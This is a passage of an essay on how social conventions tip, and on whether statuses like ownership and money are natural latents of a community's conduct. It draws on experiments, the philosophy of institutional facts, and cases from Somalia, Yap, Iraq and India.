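If people follow a practice because they expect others to, a minority may be able to overturn it by refusing to conform. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large that minority has to be. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, each group split into random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same photograph of a face. Each partner gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents otherwise. Participants didn't know how large their group was and earned nothing for a group-wide consensus, but every group soon settled on a single name.

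Confederates of the experimenters, who made up between 15% and 35% of each group, then began to insist on a different name. Each of the five trials compared a group with fewer than 25% confederates to a group with at least 25%. The attempt failed in all five groups with the smaller minorities, where on average only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. More than half of the ordinary participants adopted it in all five groups with the larger minorities, and between 72% and 100% did where the minority was 25% to 27%. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one trial, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

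Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be universal. The figure agrees with their model, in which people use whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 or so interactions. That rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. Earlier theoretical work had put the threshold as low as 10%, and observers of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% or even 40%.

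The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) report that longer memories raise the threshold in the model, to about 40% if people remember 100 encounters. The threshold falls slightly if each person meets only a few others, but stays above 20%. A committed minority of less than 10% can be enough if people like the new convention twice as much as the old one, and a committed minority can still win if people like the old one twice as much.

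Later research has made the threshold look more dependent on circumstances. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* reports a large laboratory experiment in which participants' preferences shifted gradually away from the existing norm. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) summarises its result as showing that measurable features of a population can predict where the tipping point lies. It also cites modelling work in which the critical size depends on how people meet in groups.

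In their own simulations, committed members of a minority move around a network while everyone else stays put and copies the local majority. In many versions, the new convention always takes over eventually, so the useful question becomes how long it takes. Movement speeds up the change more than anything else they varied. Their model leaves out sanctions and official authority, and the experiment by Centola and colleagues involved a choice of names with ten cents at stake. This evidence therefore bears more directly on the colour of a thread than on land law, where a court can overrule a determined minority. (Researchers have also found tipping points among language models.)

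Even a minority too small to change a practice makes that practice harder to learn from individuals. Suppose one household in five, independently of the others, uses the colours the wrong way round. Someone who knows the habits of one household has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what most of the village means by white. If she asks 25 households and goes with the majority, she is wrong only about once in 2,700 samples, so K is again a good natural latent over large groups. But as the village approaches an even split, she needs larger and larger samples, and at an exact split there is no majority practice.

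Histories also have to come from the same period. In a village that has recently tipped from one practice to another, an old man's memories may be strong evidence of a practice his grandchildren no longer follow. If we treated his history and theirs as evidence of a single K, they would seem to contradict each other, though each is accurate for its own period.

### Several communities at once

A traveller may also be unsure which community she is in. Let Pₖ be the predictions that are right for a community with practice k, and let wₖ be her probability that she is in such a community. Her overall predictions are then a mixture,

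P(X) = Σ wₖ Pₖ(X),

and K is the label that says which component of the mixture applies. The cow example has two components with equal weights, and the owner is a natural latent within each of them but not in the mixture.

A theorem about mixtures goes in the opposite direction, from the mixture to the separate communities. Suppose a latent can be computed from the observations by the same rule in every community. If it is approximately natural in the mixture, and its errors stay the same under small changes to the weights, then it is also approximately natural in each community. The colour of the threads meets the same-rule condition, since "look at the gate" works everywhere, but the owner doesn't, because the rule for getting from a colour to a person differs between villages.

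The guarantee is weaker for small communities, so a latent that works very well on average may work badly for a minority. The redundancy error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in the communities. If the overall error is ε, a community with weight wₖ in the mixture therefore has an error of at most ε / wₖ. With an overall error of 0.01 bits, the error can't exceed 0.02 bits in a community that makes up half of the mixture, but it may be as high as 0.2 bits in one that makes up 5%.

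The theorem assumes that all of an observer's parts come from the same community, even if she doesn't know which. If one history comes from a village where white means Ann and another from a village that chose its colours independently, neither history carries any information about the other village's practice. The villages might still share a more general custom, such as using thread to mark owners. That custom could be a natural latent over whole villages, while the meaning of white is a natural latent over the people in one village. Similarly, what all firs share explains the resemblance between individual firs, while what firs, elms and acacias share is a separate variable over kinds of tree.

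Uncertainty about which component applies also causes the fragility mentioned in the first section. The counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is about a communication channel, but we can restate it with two offices that each keep a ledger of a million yes-or-no entries. One observer is almost certain that the second office copies the first, and another is almost certain that the offices fill in their ledgers independently and at random. Each allows a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion, that the other is right.

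The first observer's natural latent is the contents of the ledger, a million bits, while the second observer's is empty because that observer believes the ledgers share nothing. Yet their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions. That is roughly the evidence needed to move one observer to the other's view, so sixty matching entries would persuade the second observer that the offices share their records.

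The post describes a partial repair, a way of constructing the latents so that the two observers agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the ledgers. In the general version, the guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. Some readers doubted that a repair was necessary. "The village gave up threads yesterday" is a short message, and anyone who believes it ought to stop using thread colour to find owners. One reader suggested that people who face two incompatible hypotheses keep a separate set of concepts for each, rather than blending them into one, and try to work out which set applies. The traveller would then keep one model of a village where white means Ann, another where it means Ben, and a probability for each, which she can update when she sees who does the milking.

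## Can everyone in a community be wrong about an institutional fact?

So far, the villagers have been right about who owns the cow, apart from an occasional careless household. But a whole village can be wrong about who owns a particular cow, so ownership is not simply whatever people's conduct agrees on, and the natural latent in that conduct may be only a shared opinion. It is much harder for everyone to be wrong about the practice of ownership itself.

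### Counterfeits, forgeries and recessions

Suppose someone forges a ten-euro note that no test can distinguish from a real one. Everyone treats it as money, and nobody ever finds out. Whether it is money depends on what kind of rule the community has. Thomasson, in *Social Entities*, distinguishes rules about one particular thing from rules about anything that meets certain conditions. If a community accepts that this river is its boundary, its members can't be unaware of that fact, since it holds only because they accept it. Searle's rule about dollar bills is general. It makes a bill's status depend on who issued it, and people can be wrong about that. Under such a rule, the counterfeit note is not money, even if it circulates forever.

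A community can also be unaware of an institutional fact. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, discusses Searle's example of a ten-dollar bill that drops from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards. The bill is money even though nobody ever regards it as money. Thomasson describes a society that accepts as king whoever pulls a certain sword out of a stone. If a passing foreigner pulls it out and nobody notices, the society has a rightful king it doesn't know about.

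Khalidi, however, quotes Guala's view that what counts as money depends partly on the causal properties of whatever performs money's functions. An undetected counterfeit performs all of those functions, so on this view it has a much stronger claim to being money.

A forged deed raises the same problem for property. Suppose a signed and witnessed deed is enough to transfer a cow in Ann and Ben's village. Dora, the cow's previous owner, signed a deed giving it to Ann, who was still a baby, and then Dora and her only witness died. Ben's father found the deed, burned it, forged another giving the cow to Ben, and died without telling anyone. Everyone, including Ann and Ben, now believes the cow is Ben's. The threads show his colour, he milks the cow, and the only existing deed has his name on it.

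Recessions differ from both cases because people can be in one without having the concept. A recession is a by-product of many hirings, firings and sales. Each of these depends on rules that people accept, but, as Thomasson points out, none of the rules has to mention recessions. During a recession, everyone might think the economy was doing well, or have no opinion about it. Burman (2018) lists such "opaque" facts as one of three central objections to Searle's theory. Searle claims that institutional objects exist only as long as people represent them as existing. Smit and Buekens (2023) think this implies that a social scientist must divide up the institutional world as its creators do. An economist who did that would miss any recession that the participants had no word for.

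According to Khalidi, Searle has since accepted that recessions can exist unrecognised, though he calls them "systematic fallouts" of facts that people do recognise. The two still disagree about racism. Searle argues that racists must represent other people as having a particular status. Khalidi replies that this requires racists to have a concept of race, but not a concept of racism.

The recession is the easier case for natural latents because it leaves traces in order books and wage bills even if nobody adds them up. An economist could discover it from those records a century later, so people's conduct can reveal a fact they were unaware of. The forgery is harder because the villagers act on their mistaken belief, and their conduct therefore doesn't reveal the mistake.

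A whole legal system can also be wrong about something that other people's conduct makes plain. In *Social Ontology*, Brian Epstein (2025) describes a case that the High Court of Australia decided in 1992. Eddie Mabo and other members of the Meriam people claimed title to land on Mer Island, where their people had lived since before British colonisation. Queensland argued that native title had never existed there. The court rejected the doctrine that Australia had been practically unoccupied before James Cook arrived, and considered the islanders' permanent buildings, named villages and customs about who lived where.

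If the islanders had held title all along, officials had been wrong for generations, but the islanders had not, and the way they lived was still evidence of their title. Epstein, however, asks whose conception of law should set the conditions for title. Whether "everyone" was wrong depends on whose practice we are asking about.

### Who owns the cow after a perfect forgery?

Searle holds that institutional facts exist because people collectively accept them. If this means that the owner is whoever the villagers accept as the owner, the cow is Ben's and nobody is mistaken. If they only need to accept the rule that a signed deed transfers a cow, the cow is Ann's and they are mistaken. The bill under the floorboards suggests that Searle means acceptance of the rule, at least for money.

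That reading is hard to combine with another part of his theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle makes the institutional facts at any moment depend on people's attitudes at that moment and on whatever residue the past has left. A second village could be exactly like this one today even though Dora really did give the cow to Ben there. Since the attitudes and residue are the same in both villages, the cow should have the same owner in both, although Dora signed different deeds. The same difficulty arises if a perfect counterfeit lies under the floorboards next to Searle's lost bill. Nobody has any beliefs about either piece of paper, and they differ only in which press printed them.

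Some philosophers think opinion does determine the facts about at least some statuses. Ásta argues that people acquire a gender or a race in a given setting through the judgments of others, much as a pitch in baseball becomes a strike when the umpire calls it one. The umpire is trying to judge where the ball went, but his call stands even if he is wrong. Epstein sketches, but does not endorse, a similar view of property, on which land belongs to whoever everyone believes occupied it first. People find such views appealing because a fact nobody believes seems unable to affect anyone's behaviour.

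On this view, Ben would own the cow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ásta's account can rest on how people are disposed to judge, not only on what they currently believe. In that case it matters what the villagers would say if they could see the burned deed, and they would presumably say that the cow was Ann's.

Khalidi thinks the answer depends on the kind of institutional fact. When officials decide who is a permanent resident of a country, their decision usually stands even if they wrongly believe that an applicant has a criminal record. (Some land registers treat transfers in a similar way.) By contrast, two countries could slide from a border skirmish into a war that neither declared and nobody recognised at the time. Historians could establish this later from the number of troops, the casualties and the length of the fighting. Searle imagines a Paris cocktail party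 that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz, and he insists that it is still a party because people take it to be one. Khalidi answers that a judge or a sociologist could correctly call it a brawl, even if everyone there disagreed.

The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris defines social objects by the formula "Object = Inscribed Act", which means that a social object is an act involving at least two people that leaves a record on paper, in a computer or in someone's memory. This accounts for debts, which have no physical object to serve as the X in "X counts as Y". It also explains why nobody can make a banknote just by drawing one. Ben's deed fails Ferraris's test because it records an act that never took place. But Ann's claim seems to fail too, since no record of Dora's gift survives, even in memory. If the formula is read strictly, nobody owns the cow. Of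 all these theories, Ferraris's comes closest to making redundancy part of what a status is, although it requires only a single record.

Epstein's own approach uses a distinction from the first section. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his terms, whatever sets up a social category *anchors* it, and the facts that make something an instance of the category *ground* its status. Epstein finds much the same division in what Samuel Pufendorf wrote about property in 1672. Pufendorf thought that a tacit agreement sets up property in a society, and that the conditions for owning something depend on its terms. For example, in some societies an animal caught on someone else's land belongs to the person who caught it, and in others it belongs to the landowner.

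In the village, people's habits anchor the rule about deeds, and Dora's signature grounds Ann's ownership. The villagers could abolish the rule by giving up those habits, but being mistaken about what Dora signed doesn't make the cow Ben's.

The distinction turns a dispute about the nature of ownership into a question about which rule this community has, and these villagers have a rule about deeds. The distinction does not by itself show that Ann owns the cow, because a different community could anchor the rule that a cow belongs to whoever everyone thinks received it, and there the cow would be Ben's.

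Some philosophers deny that the distinction is sharp. Jonathan Schaffer and Katherine Hawley accept that it is useful in practice but treat anchors as further grounds. Past events seem to help constitute some present facts, though other philosophers doubt that they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a mark seems to be a footprint only if a foot made it, and that a person is President of the United States only if an election has taken place.

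### One event and many habits

Epstein's distinction fits the formalism well. Let G be the person to whom Dora gave the cow, and let K include the rule about deeds as well as the meaning of the threads. The owner is then a function of both:

S = f(K, G).

This is true whether we call K an anchor or just another ground. An observer can learn K from almost anyone, because it is present in everyone's habits. Dora's gift happened only once, and the threads depend on it only through what the villagers believe about it. If X is everything an observer can see in the village, then

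H(S | X) ≤ H(K | X) + H(G | X, K).

The traveller was uncertain about the owner because she was uncertain about the practice, H(K | X). The villagers have no doubt about the practice, but they can still be uncertain about what Dora did, H(G | X, K). A status is therefore natural given the practice only if the events that settle it leave reliable traces. The threads, the deed and the neighbours' answers normally agree with one another and indicate the real owner, but after a successful forgery they still agree while indicating the wrong one.

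The villagers can't all make this kind of mistake about what the threads mean. If a rumour convinced every villager that white meant Ben, and they all tied and read their threads accordingly, white would mean Ben, because they would have changed the practice. Thomasson makes a similar point about money, which can't exist unless people accept particular things as money or accept rules about what counts as money. People can still be wrong about why a practice holds. They may believe, for example, that God appointed their king, when he is king only because they accept him.

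### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single rumour or forgery has misled the whole village about the cow. Let R be 1 if this has happened and 0 if it hasn't, independently of who the owner is, and suppose everyone knows that white means Ann. Every thread is then

Xᵢ = S XOR R.

Seeing one thread leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the owner, as it did when households made separate mistakes. But seeing more threads, even those on every gate in the village, no longer reduces that uncertainty, because either every household has made the same mistake or none has.

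The owner fails mediation by the same amount. Someone who knows the real owner and sees one wrong thread can predict that all the others are wrong too, so

I(X₁; X₂ | S) = H(R) ≈ 0.286 bits.

Over a village of 50 households, Wentworth and Lorell's measure of the mediation error comes to 49 × 0.286, or about 14 bits.

In practice, villagers can make both kinds of mistake. In the last column of this table, there is a 5% chance of a shared rumour, and each household also has a 5% chance of tying a thread that doesn't match its belief.

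| | Separate mistakes | One shared rumour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the owner after one household | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0.453 bits |
| Doubt after 25 households | almost 0 | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Dependence between two households, given the owner | 0 | 0.286 bits | 0.089 bits |
| Dependence between two groups of 25, given the owner | 0 | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |

Asking more people removes the careless mistakes but does not correct the rumour. If both kinds of mistake occur, larger groups also make mediation worse, because their answers show more clearly what the whole village believes.

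The variable that meets both conditions is S XOR R, the person the villagers *believe* to be the owner. Any one thread reveals it, and nothing else connects the threads. The real owner mediates with an error of 0.286 bits, so "Mediator Determines Redund" implies that someone who knows the real owner has at most 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the believed owner. The uncertainty here is exactly 0.286 bits, so the bound can't be improved.

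Seeing a whole herd doesn't help the villagers either, although it helped the traveller, who lacked only a single rule. If each of 100 cows has an independent 5% chance of a false rumour, the villagers lack about 29 bits of information about who owns the cows. On average, five cows have the wrong thread, and nobody can tell which ones.

They need evidence that the rumour could not have affected. Suppose a clerk in the next town keeps a list of deeds that is right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the village's rumours. Checking the list reduces the doubt about who owns a cow from 0.286 bits to 0.044, which asking another thousand villagers could not do. The list differs from the threads for about 6% of cows, and in those cases the list is right 84% of the time.

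The 5% figure is only an illustration. If a rumour misled the whole village about one cow in a thousand, the doubt would be 0.011 bits, and the real owner would again be a good approximate natural latent. So how close a status comes to meeting the conditions depends on how often mistakes reach everyone, and we can't learn that by counting the people who agree.

### Is Ben's ownership as real as Harry Potter?

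Wentworth and Lorell's account of fictional things at first seems to favour Ben. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they imagine a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. A viewer can still predict that a shiny spot on the object will be there later, or discover a scratch she had missed. They argue that the object is "a thing" exactly to the extent that the pictures can be described compactly as many views of one object. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, because the books and films are much easier to predict when treated as depictions of the same boy. Their main subject is human values, which they think people can know about only through the reward signals in their brains.

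By this measure, Ben's ownership counts as a thing, because "Ben owns the cow" is a very short summary of the threads, the forged deed and the neighbours' answers. A visitor who relied on "Ann owns the cow" would make worse predictions, because it doesn't summarise anything that anyone can observe.

Wentworth and Lorell do allow for misleading evidence. If the left half of the screen turns blue, the viewer concludes that the television is faulty, not that half the object has turned into a blue square, because she knows how televisions break. The villagers know how people forge deeds, so they could similarly conclude that the deed was forged if they found a sheet on which Ben's father had practised Dora's signature. But a perfect forgery would leave no such evidence for them to find.

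In the discussion under *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a reader asked about the role of the author. The reply was that the Harry in J. K. Rowling's head may differ from the Harry in the books, and that people can choose which one to talk about. The villagers don't have that choice about the cow's status. Under their rule, the cow belongs to the person named in Dora's deed, so their records are about something that happened outside the records, and the villagers can be wrong about it.

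Another reply compares the brain's reward signals to a messaging app's database, which engineers treat as the authority on what users wrote even if they once had to restore it from a faster, less stable copy. The threads are like that copy. The villagers can consult them quickly and could use them to reconstruct a lost list of deeds, but if a thread conflicts with a genuine deed, the deed takes precedence.

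The two cases also differ in the doubt that remains after all the evidence is in. The same discussion considers a simple model of a gas in which someone knows the speed of every particle. She is still very slightly unsure of the temperature, because slightly different temperatures could have produced the same speeds, and the gas contains nothing else for her to find out. The villagers' remaining 0.286 bits of doubt are about an event, because Dora signed one deed and not the other, even if nobody can now discover which.

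Communities can also correct their records. If Dora's diary turned up in an attic, the villagers would say that the cow had been Ann's all along, not that it became hers that morning, and she might ask Ben to pay for years of milk. Wentworth and Lorell similarly distinguish a change in the object on the screen from a change in the viewer's beliefs about it.

These corrections make the real owner useful for prediction after all. If 5% of 1,000 cows are with the wrong person, and evidence eventually surfaces for one in ten of those, five cows will go to the people named in their original deeds without a sale or a gift. A villager who distinguishes the real owner from the believed one can explain all five transfers with the rule she already has, while someone who tracks only the believed owner would need separate rules for diaries, confessions and practice signatures.

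If no trace of a cow's history remains, knowing who really owns it doesn't help you predict anything once you know who the villagers believe owns it. The cow is still Ann's by the village's own rule, but nobody could infer that even from examining the whole village.

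## How widely are money and property recorded?

Nearly every trade shows which notes a community treats as money, but a particular balance may be recorded in only one ledger. Likewise, everyone's habits reflect the general rules of ownership, but a single deed may be the only evidence of who owns a certain field. Whether a status is close to natural given the practice therefore depends on which parts of the world record it, how many of them could disappear without erasing it, and which one people follow when they conflict.

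A fact with many separate records is much more likely to survive a large loss of records. If a disaster destroyed 99% of a community's records at random, a fact with one record would have a 1% chance of surviving, compared with 99.3% for a fact with 500 separate records.

### Notes and balances

The shared practice, K, includes the fact that ten-euro notes are money. Like the meaning of white thread, this fact has left traces in everyone's history, so someone who knows what buying looks like can learn it from almost anyone. Ann's €100 bank balance is a status under that practice, and hardly anyone has evidence of it.

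Suppose Ann's balance is equally likely to be any whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023, which makes 10 bits of uncertainty. A shopkeeper who sees her payment of €30 go through can rule out only the 30 balances below €30, so 9.96 bits remain. He still knows almost nothing about how much money Ann has, even though he understands what money is.

The balance is a natural latent over a much smaller set of parts, such as the bank's ledger and Ann's printed statement. Either one is enough to determine the balance, and they need not share any other information about the account. But the statement is printed from the ledger, so a mistake in the ledger is copied to the statement, just as the rumour reached every household in the village. If Ann disputes the figure, the bank will go by its ledger unless she has independent evidence, such as a deposit receipt.

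Some payment systems record balances more widely. Thousands of computers each keep the history of Bitcoin payments, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the balance at every address from any one copy. When copies conflict, the software follows the valid version that took the most computing work to produce. Cash is at the other extreme. If Ann burns a banknote that nobody else knew she had, no record remains that anyone could use to replace it.

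### Money as a substitute for memory

Cash can work with so few records because it replaces a much larger record of people's past dealings. In *Money Is Memory* (1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota compared two versions of an economy in which people can't bind themselves to return a favour later. In one, they have money, which he defines as an object in fixed supply that nobody can consume or use to make anything. In the other, each person instead knows the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or through others. He proved that people with this knowledge can sustain any pattern of trade that people with money can.

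The idea behind the result is that people with good enough memories can keep imaginary balances. A baker's balance goes up when she gives someone bread and down when someone mends her shoes:

balance = starting balance + value given − value received.

People then refuse to serve anyone whose balance would fall below zero. The formula uses only the baker's history, so anyone who knows that history can work out how many notes she would have been holding. Memory can also support some arrangements that money can't. Neighbours who remember everything can tell a cobbler whose workshop burned down from one who never did any work, and help only the first, even though both have the same amount of money.

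Money therefore lets strangers trade without knowing each other's histories. If everyone could infer a person's balance from everyone else's conduct, that balance would be closer to a natural latent, but the community would have much less use for cash.

The stone money of Yap, an island group in the western Pacific, is closer to Kocherlakota's economy with memory. William Henry Furness described it in *The Island of Stone Money* (1910). The largest stones are too heavy to move easily, so they often stay in place when they change owners, and the islanders remember whose they are. Furness heard of one family whose wealth rested on a stone that had sunk in a storm generations earlier. Nobody living had seen it, but everyone agreed that the family still owned it and could spend it. Losing the stone made no difference because the record of ownership was in people's memories, so it would have been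 worse for people to forget.

Furness also says that the German administration of the islands failed to get people to repair their paths until an official painted black crosses on the most valuable stones to claim them for the government. The islanders then repaired the paths, and the administration had the crosses removed. These are a visitor's anecdotes, and the story of the sunken stone was already old when he heard it, but they illustrate how little needs to change physically when ownership changes.

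### When authority and acceptance come apart

States usually support their money by requiring creditors to accept it and by accepting it for taxes. Most money also has a long history of use, so it is hard to tell how much each kind of support matters. Luther and White use the case of Somalia to separate these effects in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*.

Somalia introduced its shilling notes in 1962 without any promise to redeem them. Their design barely changed for much of the next three decades. In January 1991 the government collapsed and looters destroyed the central bank, but the notes kept circulating. On 31 March 1992 a dollar was worth 3,800 shillings. People making large payments often used dollars and took shillings as change, while market traders and poorer people used shillings for most purchases.

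The regional government of Somaliland, in the north-west, may have supported the shilling by accepting it in taxes until January 1995, and the regional government of Puntland, in the north-east, may have supported it from August 1998. Luther and White therefore claim only that the shilling had no state support from January to May 1991 and from January 1995 to August 1998.

They explain its survival as a coordination problem. In a simple version, a trader gives up bread worth 1 to her for a note that will buy something worth 1.25 if the next person accepts it. She expects to gain if she thinks the chance of acceptance is above 80%. When everyone is confident that others will accept the notes, everyone accepts them, which justifies the confidence. A general expectation that the notes will be refused is self-confirming in the same way.

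Some economic models represent state support for a money as the share of traders who are government agents instructed to accept it. Luther and White argue that the shilling needed some of these traders when it was launched, but none after nearly thirty years. By then, people had seen others accept the notes and had no reason to expect that to change.

The Somali shilling survived better than the rule about who could issue it. General Mohamed Farrah Aideed, a faction leader, ordered about 165 billion shillings from a Canadian printer in 1996, and businessmen in Mogadishu imported another 60 billion in 2001. According to *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia* (Mubarak, 2002), forged notes from competing factions filled the gap the state had left, and people came to accept them. *Money without a Government*, a blog post quoting David Pilling's report in the *Financial Times*,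 puts the share of fake notes at up to 98%.

Traders in Somalia knew that forged shillings were everywhere and took them anyway, which changed what counted as a shilling. Nearly all the country's cash was counterfeit if a shilling has to come from the central bank. When the government later planned official notes with help from the International Monetary Fund, it had to discuss a rate at which people could exchange the fakes. A single undetected forgery, by contrast, leaves the practice unchanged, so the villagers in the last section could be wrong about their cow.

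In April 2026 the habit of accepting shillings broke down too, when many traders in Mogadishu stopped taking them. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *Somalia: Halt in Circulation of the Shilling Batters Small Businesses* describes a displaced woman, Habiba Abdirahman Ali, who tried to restock her shop with savings of five million shillings, about $150. Suppliers refused the money, and she closed the shop on 17 April. She owed wholesalers about half of the shillings in her till, but they would no longer accept them.

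Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *The Somali Shilling Retreats as the Local Economy Goes Digital* quotes a trader whose knife sharpener asked for a phone payment instead of 7,000 shillings. Merchants said they had stopped using the currency because they could not buy new stock with it. The shilling had survived without a state because people expected others to accept it, and they were losing that expectation. allAfrica's *Somalia's Finance Ministry Says National Currency Will Be Printed Soon* (2026) reports that by November the finance minister had taken amendments to the central bank law to the Senate and the ministry was promising new notes.

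In northern Iraq, people kept using notes that a functioning government had cancelled. Before the Gulf War, Iraq used high-quality notes printed in Britain, which people called "Swiss" dinars because the plates were supposed to have come from Switzerland. Under sanctions, the government began printing cheaper notes, and in May 1993 it withdrew the old 25-dinar note. The Kurdish north was outside its control, and most people there could not exchange their notes, so they went on spending them. Nobody could print more. When Iraq introduced a new currency in 2003, one Swiss dinar was worth 150 new dinars, while the cheaper notes were exchanged one for one.

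Past acceptance may not fully explain the Iraqi case. In his 2004 lecture *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, pointed out that the Swiss dinar rose against the dollar as the removal of Saddam Hussein became more likely. People seem to have expected a future government to honour it. Some holders of Somali shillings may have had a similar hope, even during the periods without a state.

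India's government had much more control over what people accepted. On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These notes made up about 86% of the country's cash by value. People could still deposit them in banks until the end of December, and they returned about 99% of them. Some traders accepted the old notes for a while, usually because they expected to deposit them.

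An observer who had studied a thousand purchases in India on 7 November would have been wrong about the notes two days later, because one announcement had changed what everyone expected of everyone else. Trades are very reliable evidence of a note's status, but only for the period in which they occur. In a country with an effective central bank, a single decree may be better evidence of a note's future status than all past trades.

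A decree can also end the legal-tender status of some notes but not of others that look much alike. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan's central bank is withdrawing 500-pound notes issued in 2023 or earlier. Holders can exchange them until 31 December 2026, after which only 500-pound notes issued after 2023 will be legal tender.

### What people call money

Some people would say that an old Sudanese note will no longer be money in January, and others that it will be old money. In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) tested intuitions of this kind in four online studies, each with about 200 people.

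In the first study, 195 participants read about "post-America", a society in the ruins of the United States after a viral outbreak. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve no longer exist, and people use either cigarettes or shells to pay for things. Participants rated the statement "This is money" from 1 (total disagreement) to 6 (total agreement). The average rating for cigarettes or shells was 4.48 when people in the story used them for payment and 1.62 when they did not.

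Dollar bills averaged 3.75, close to the middle of the scale, but few participants were undecided. Of the participants, 37% gave the highest rating and 28% the lowest. Nearly everyone understood the story, since the statement that the bills counted as money in post-America averaged only 1.57. Many participants thought a dollar bill could be money without counting as money in post-America.

Familiarity with dollars does not explain this. In the second study, 206 people read about an island where X-shaped pieces of metal served as "kayan" until the islanders switched to shells. The old pieces averaged 3.68 and the shells 4.32. Over the two studies, roughly 40% of participants judged an object only by its current place in society, 25% only by what its makers had intended, and 30% by both. Neither education in general nor education in economics predicted which answer people gave.

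The third study separated three features that usually occur together: whether people had made an object to be money, whether they now used it for payment, and whether they recognised it as a means of payment. Its 198 participants judged eight objects, one for each combination. Recognition raised the ratings most, by 2.03 points, compared with 1.22 for use and 1.14 for original purpose.

| The object has only this feature | Average rating (1 to 6) |
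|---|---|
| People recognise it as a means of payment | 3.86 |
| People use it for payment | 3.17 |
| People originally made it to be money | 3.07 |

Participants disagreed most about whether being used as a medium of exchange is enough to make something money. About 42% treated it as enough, and the rest did not. This roughly matches the dispute among philosophers about whether something is money if it performs money's functions, or only if people also recognise it as money.

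In this study, however, "recognition" meant that both local norms and the government treated the object as a means of payment. We therefore can't infer from the result what participants would say about Somalia, where people accepted the notes without a government to recognise them.

In the last study, 195 people listed three properties of money, and two further groups rated the most common ones. Physical properties came to mind more often than social ones, but the social ones seemed more important to participants. "Medium of exchange" and "paper" came up almost equally often, 75 and 68 times, but 96% of the participants asked said exchange was a central property of money, and 66% said paper was.

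Guala and colleagues conclude that people think of money mainly as a position in society that an object can occupy. Their evidence comes entirely from users of one online platform, so the conclusion may not hold everywhere. It also can't settle what money is unless people's judgments help make something money, which is disputed.

The split over old dollars suggests that the word "money" covers two variables. One is what an object's makers intended, which anyone familiar with printed currency can often tell from the object itself, even if the society that used it is gone. The other is the object's current status, which depends on how people treat it now. One word is enough when the two agree, but anyone testing whether "money" is a natural latent has to specify which variable they mean.

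### Could anything be money?

One could argue that acceptance alone doesn't make something money, because most things can't function as money. Ice melts, and leaves are too easy to collect. Metal keeps better than grain, which keeps better than root vegetables.

Somalia gives this reply some support. Știrile ProTV's *After 35 Years of Fake or Damaged Banknotes, Somalia Prepares the Shilling's Return* reports that the notes businesses increasingly refused from April 2026 were damaged, and that some people had been tying torn notes together with string. Printing costs also limited the supply. Luther and White estimate that importing new notes had stopped being profitable by 2002, assuming each note cost about two cents to bring in. The shilling's value depended on the condition of the notes and the cost of supplying them, as well as on what people expected of each other.

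Such constraints help an outside observer. If she begins with 1,000 equally likely candidates for a community's money, she has almost 10 bits of uncertainty. If only eight are durable, scarce and easy to divide, her uncertainty falls to 3 bits. Her uncertainty about the practice limits her uncertainty about a status, so ruling out candidates on physical grounds helps with both.

The observer could narrow the search further by using the functions of money. She could look for something that nearly everyone accepts in exchange for nearly everything, and that people pass on instead of using up. In Somalia before 2026, this would have led her to the shilling. White thread gave the traveller no comparable clue.

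But we can't identify everything that people count as money by its function. Guala and colleagues mention the one-cent euro coin, which people recognise as money but rarely spend, and the noodles and stamps that prisoners trade, which may work as money whether or not the prisoners think of them that way. We can also learn little about a bank balance from physical constraints, because it has no material form of its own. The record must be hard to alter and easy to check, but paper books, a bank's computers or thousands of copies on strangers' machines can all meet that requirement. And we can't learn from the function of money that Ann has €100, so the reply has almost no force for that particular status, though it is stronger for the general status of being money.

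### Three ways to keep track of a field

Land ownership depends heavily on a community's choice of record. Suppose Ann owns a field, and someone forges her signature to sell it to Carl, who pays a fair price and suspects nothing.

| People go by | Where the evidence is | Effect of the forged sale |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Who farms the field and whom the neighbours ask before crossing it | None, unless Carl takes over the field |
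| A chain of deeds | Every past transfer, back to some accepted starting point | None in law, so Ann is still the owner |
| A conclusive register | One official entry | Carl becomes the owner once he is registered |

Possession is the most visible evidence of ownership, but the possessor is often not the owner. A tenant may farm a field for thirty years without owning it. In many legal systems, however, someone who openly occupies land without permission for long enough, often ten years or more, can become its owner, even if someone else holds perfect deeds to it.

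Deeds identify the owner more precisely, but each seller can pass on only what she owns. If Carl doesn't own the field and sells it to Dan, who sells it to Eve, neither Dan nor Eve becomes its owner. Errors therefore build up along the chain. If each transfer has an independent 1% chance of a hidden defect, a chain of 20 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. A buyer can hire someone to check the old documents, but a good forgery may pass, which is why a forged deed caused the village so much trouble.

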